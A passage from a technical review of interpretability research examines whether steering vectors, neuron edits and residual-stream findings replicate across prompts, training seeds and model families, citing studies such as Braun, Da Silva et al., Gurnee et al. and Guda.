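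In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis with a very similar design, Braun (2026) tested steering vectors on 36 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. A vector that steers a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the direction the model uses for it.

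Braun also found that a vector is more likely to be reliable when the individual differences averaged to make it point in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour are well separated along it. Similar directions matter because the average of conflicting differences can move some examples the wrong way. For example, if one pair of answers differs by (1, 0.2) and another by (−0.8, 0.2), the average is (0.1, 0.2). Its dot product with the second difference is −0.04, so adding the average moves the second example slightly away from its target.

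For a single dimension, measuring agreement in direction only requires counting the pairs in which the dimension is higher with the behaviour and the pairs in which it is lower. If it is higher in 55 pairs and lower in 45, adding the same amount on every prompt is unlikely to work reliably. This check takes only a few lines of code, but Braun's evidence for it comes from whole vectors rather than single dimensions.

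### The same procedure in other models

Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 with added instructions. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. Each model had its own vectors, so the study replicated only the procedure, and in only two models.

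*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, with less encouraging results. It tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

- DoLa compares the final next-token probabilities with those calculated from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability grew in between. It changes the output probabilities and leaves the activations alone.
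- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to the residual stream is supposed to make the model perform the task without examples.
- A task vector is a whole residual vector from a prompt with examples. It replaces the residual vector at the same layer in a prompt without examples.

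The original DoLa study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using TruthfulQA questions with a single right answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in Llama-7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. It was unchanged in five models and fell in three, most in Qwen2-72B, from 44% to 39%. These results use the best settings for each model, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failures. DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually through the layers. But the probabilities of right and wrong answers typically stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to separate them.

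The researchers tested function and task vectors on 11 word tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translations. They compared the edited model's accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which the edited model recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
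|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, tuned | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even the tuned results are optimistic. For each task, the researchers tried eight choices for the number of attention heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. They reported the best accuracy on 50 word pairs, apparently without a separate test set. Even so, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy in only about half of the combinations.

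The best settings also differed between models and tasks. In Mistral-7B, the function vector for capitals did nothing useful until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model, although function vectors are supposed to need only a few. Models with further training after pretraining, such as chat training, responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures, including their size, vocabulary and type of attention, but found no clear pattern. So there is no dependable way to tell beforehand whether a procedure that works in one model will work in another.

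### Matching neurons between training runs

Two training runs of the same model can differ only in their random seed, so they are the easiest place to look for matching units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching MLP neurons, mainly in five runs each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium. They recorded every neuron's value on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons from different runs. A correlation of 1 means two neurons rise and fall together perfectly.

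With tens of thousands of candidates, any neuron's best match will be fairly good by chance. The researchers therefore also looked for each neuron's best match among randomly rotated axes of each layer. This is the control suggested earlier for residual dimensions, applied to neurons. They subtracted this baseline from the neuron's best real match, averaged the difference over the four other runs, and called the neuron universal if the average exceeded 0.5.

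Only 1.23% of neurons passed in GPT2-medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small, even though each model's runs shared the same architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the result means that most neurons in one run have no close counterpart in another.

The neurons that do have counterparts are usually easier to understand. They are inactive on most text and respond strongly to something specific, such as one word, a comma just before the current token, a position in the text, or a medical topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, one of these neurons responds to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Many of these neurons in the later layers raise or lower the scores of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

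Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium has a long output vector but barely favours any token over another. Setting the neuron to larger values greatly increased the divisor in the final LayerNorm, which shrank the differences between logits and made the model's predictions less certain. The ranking of the correct token hardly changed. An effect that works entirely through normalisation can therefore be a unit's function and not a side effect of editing it. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because forcing the neuron to a fixed value doesn't prove that the model uses it to express uncertainty, and raising it sometimes made the predictions more certain.

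Finding neurons with similar activations in two runs doesn't show that editing them has the same effect. Testing that would require editing the matched neurons in both runs and comparing the changes in output.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in five runs of GPT2-small, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off: the later one would have been 11.33% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% with one of 0.6. They are close to the earlier 4.16% but not directly comparable, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of runs separately instead of averaging over four. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training were still universal at the next.

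The study also reports that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the output probabilities substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons had little effect. The second result is hard to believe if taken literally, because it would mean that GPT2-small's output barely depends on about 94% of its MLP neurons. The comparison may have zeroed only a sample of the other neurons, since the study also calls them control neurons.

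Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the subtracted baseline could produce the same pattern. If this baseline, the best match among rotated axes, rises with model size, fewer neurons will pass the threshold even if their real matches are just as good. For example, a neuron with a best match of 0.8 passes when the baseline is 0.25 but fails when it is 0.35. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third the share of universal neurons.

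One could apply the same method to residual dimensions by recording all 768 dimensions of GPT2-small in two runs, finding the best match for each, and comparing it with the best match among rotated axes. The matching should use absolute correlations because signs can differ between runs. The rotation argument suggests that few dimensions other than the outliers might match well, but none of these studies tested this.

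### A shared ordering with very different sizes

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, looked for a pattern that holds across model families. The main experiments cover ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Guda divides the residual vector into four parts at right angles to one another:

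- P is the part along the unembedding direction of the token the model is about to predict.
- D lies along the directions in which what remains differs most between prompts. It has at most 12 dimensions.
- S lies along the directions with the next largest differences, and has at most 16 dimensions.
- F is everything else, which amounts to thousands of dimensions.

"Dimensions" here are independent directions, each of which may combine all the entries of the residual stream. Guda calculates them separately for each model and set of prompts.

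In one experiment, Guda edited each part once, about an eighth of the way through the model, and measured the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities. Scrambling F without changing its length had by far the largest effect. Edits to D and S had much smaller effects, between 0.005 and 0.052 nats on average, and the edit to P had none. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.)

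Scrambling F had an average effect of 2.8 nats, but the effect ranged from 1.0 to 7.2 nats across models. At 1.0 nat, the probabilities in the two runs typically differ by a factor of about 2.7, and at 7.2 nats by a factor of about 1,300. The same edit can therefore have very different effects on two models even if F matters most in both.

Much of the shared ordering results from the experiment's design. F contains nearly all the dimensions, so scrambling it changes most of the vector, and Guda notes that its large effect is a total over thousands of dimensions. The edit to P was a rotation, which can't change a part with only one dimension, so we can't learn anything about P from its zero effect. Halving F instead of scrambling it had an effect of only 0.047 nats, about the same as rotating D.

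Guda takes the gap between the effects of scrambling and halving F as evidence that its direction matters more than its length. But scrambling moves F by about 1.41 times its length, while halving moves it by only half its length. If F makes up most of the vector, normalisation also undoes much of the halving before the next block receives it. A fairer comparison would use two edits that move the normalised vector equally far.

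The models also differed in how closely D returned to its original direction after the edit. By the second-to-last layer, it was within 2 degrees in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design. In GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, D was still almost 5 degrees off, and up to about 30 degrees off on a more varied set of prompts. An early edit could therefore fade in one model and persist in another, even if its initial effect was the same.

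A second experiment rotated either D or S at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the model. Rotating D changed the text after an average of 1.2 tokens, the figure given earlier, while rotating S took 5.6. D acted sooner than S in all ten models. Most families contribute two models, so these aren't ten independent tests, but even if each of the six families counts only once, the chance of all six agreeing by luck is 1 in 32. The pattern may partly reflect the size of the edit, though, because D varies more between prompts than S does, so rotating D probably moves the vector further. The gap between the two effects averaged 4.5 tokens, with a standard deviation of 3.0 between models, so here too the order was much more consistent than the size of the gap.

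### Dimensions, neurons and directions compared

The table combines these results with the experiments from earlier sections.

| Kind of replication | Single residual dimensions | MLP neurons | Directions and subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit, new prompts | Removing one outlier raises BERT's average loss on Wikipedia text | One neuron changes most of 50 capital questions; groups of 12 mostly fail on other two-step questions | Steering vectors help on average but work backwards on up to about half of the inputs |
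| Same procedure, new model | Six models each have an entry that triggers massive activations | Searches find a steerable neuron in five models and answer-changing groups in three | Function and task vectors work in some models and fail in others |
| Matched unit across seeds | Not tested in these studies | About 1% to 6% of neurons match by activation | Not tested in these studies |
| Same general pattern across families | Outliers favour common words in five of eight decoders, but only as a set | In GPT2 and Pythia, neurons that promote groups of tokens give way to ones that suppress them near the output | The order of effects is the same in ten models, but their sizes differ widely |

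The single-dimension results concern unusual dimensions, such as outliers, and the effects are general damage or the formation of massive activations. None of these studies shows that editing an ordinary dimension reliably changes a particular answer on new prompts or in a second model.

Results for directions can't fill that gap. A steering vector of length 5 spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions changes each by only about 0.11. If the vector works, the effect comes from the whole combination, and changing dimension 731 alone by 0.11 would probably do nothing noticeable. Changing dimension 731 by the full 5 might still have an effect even if the vector fails, because that edit is in a different direction.
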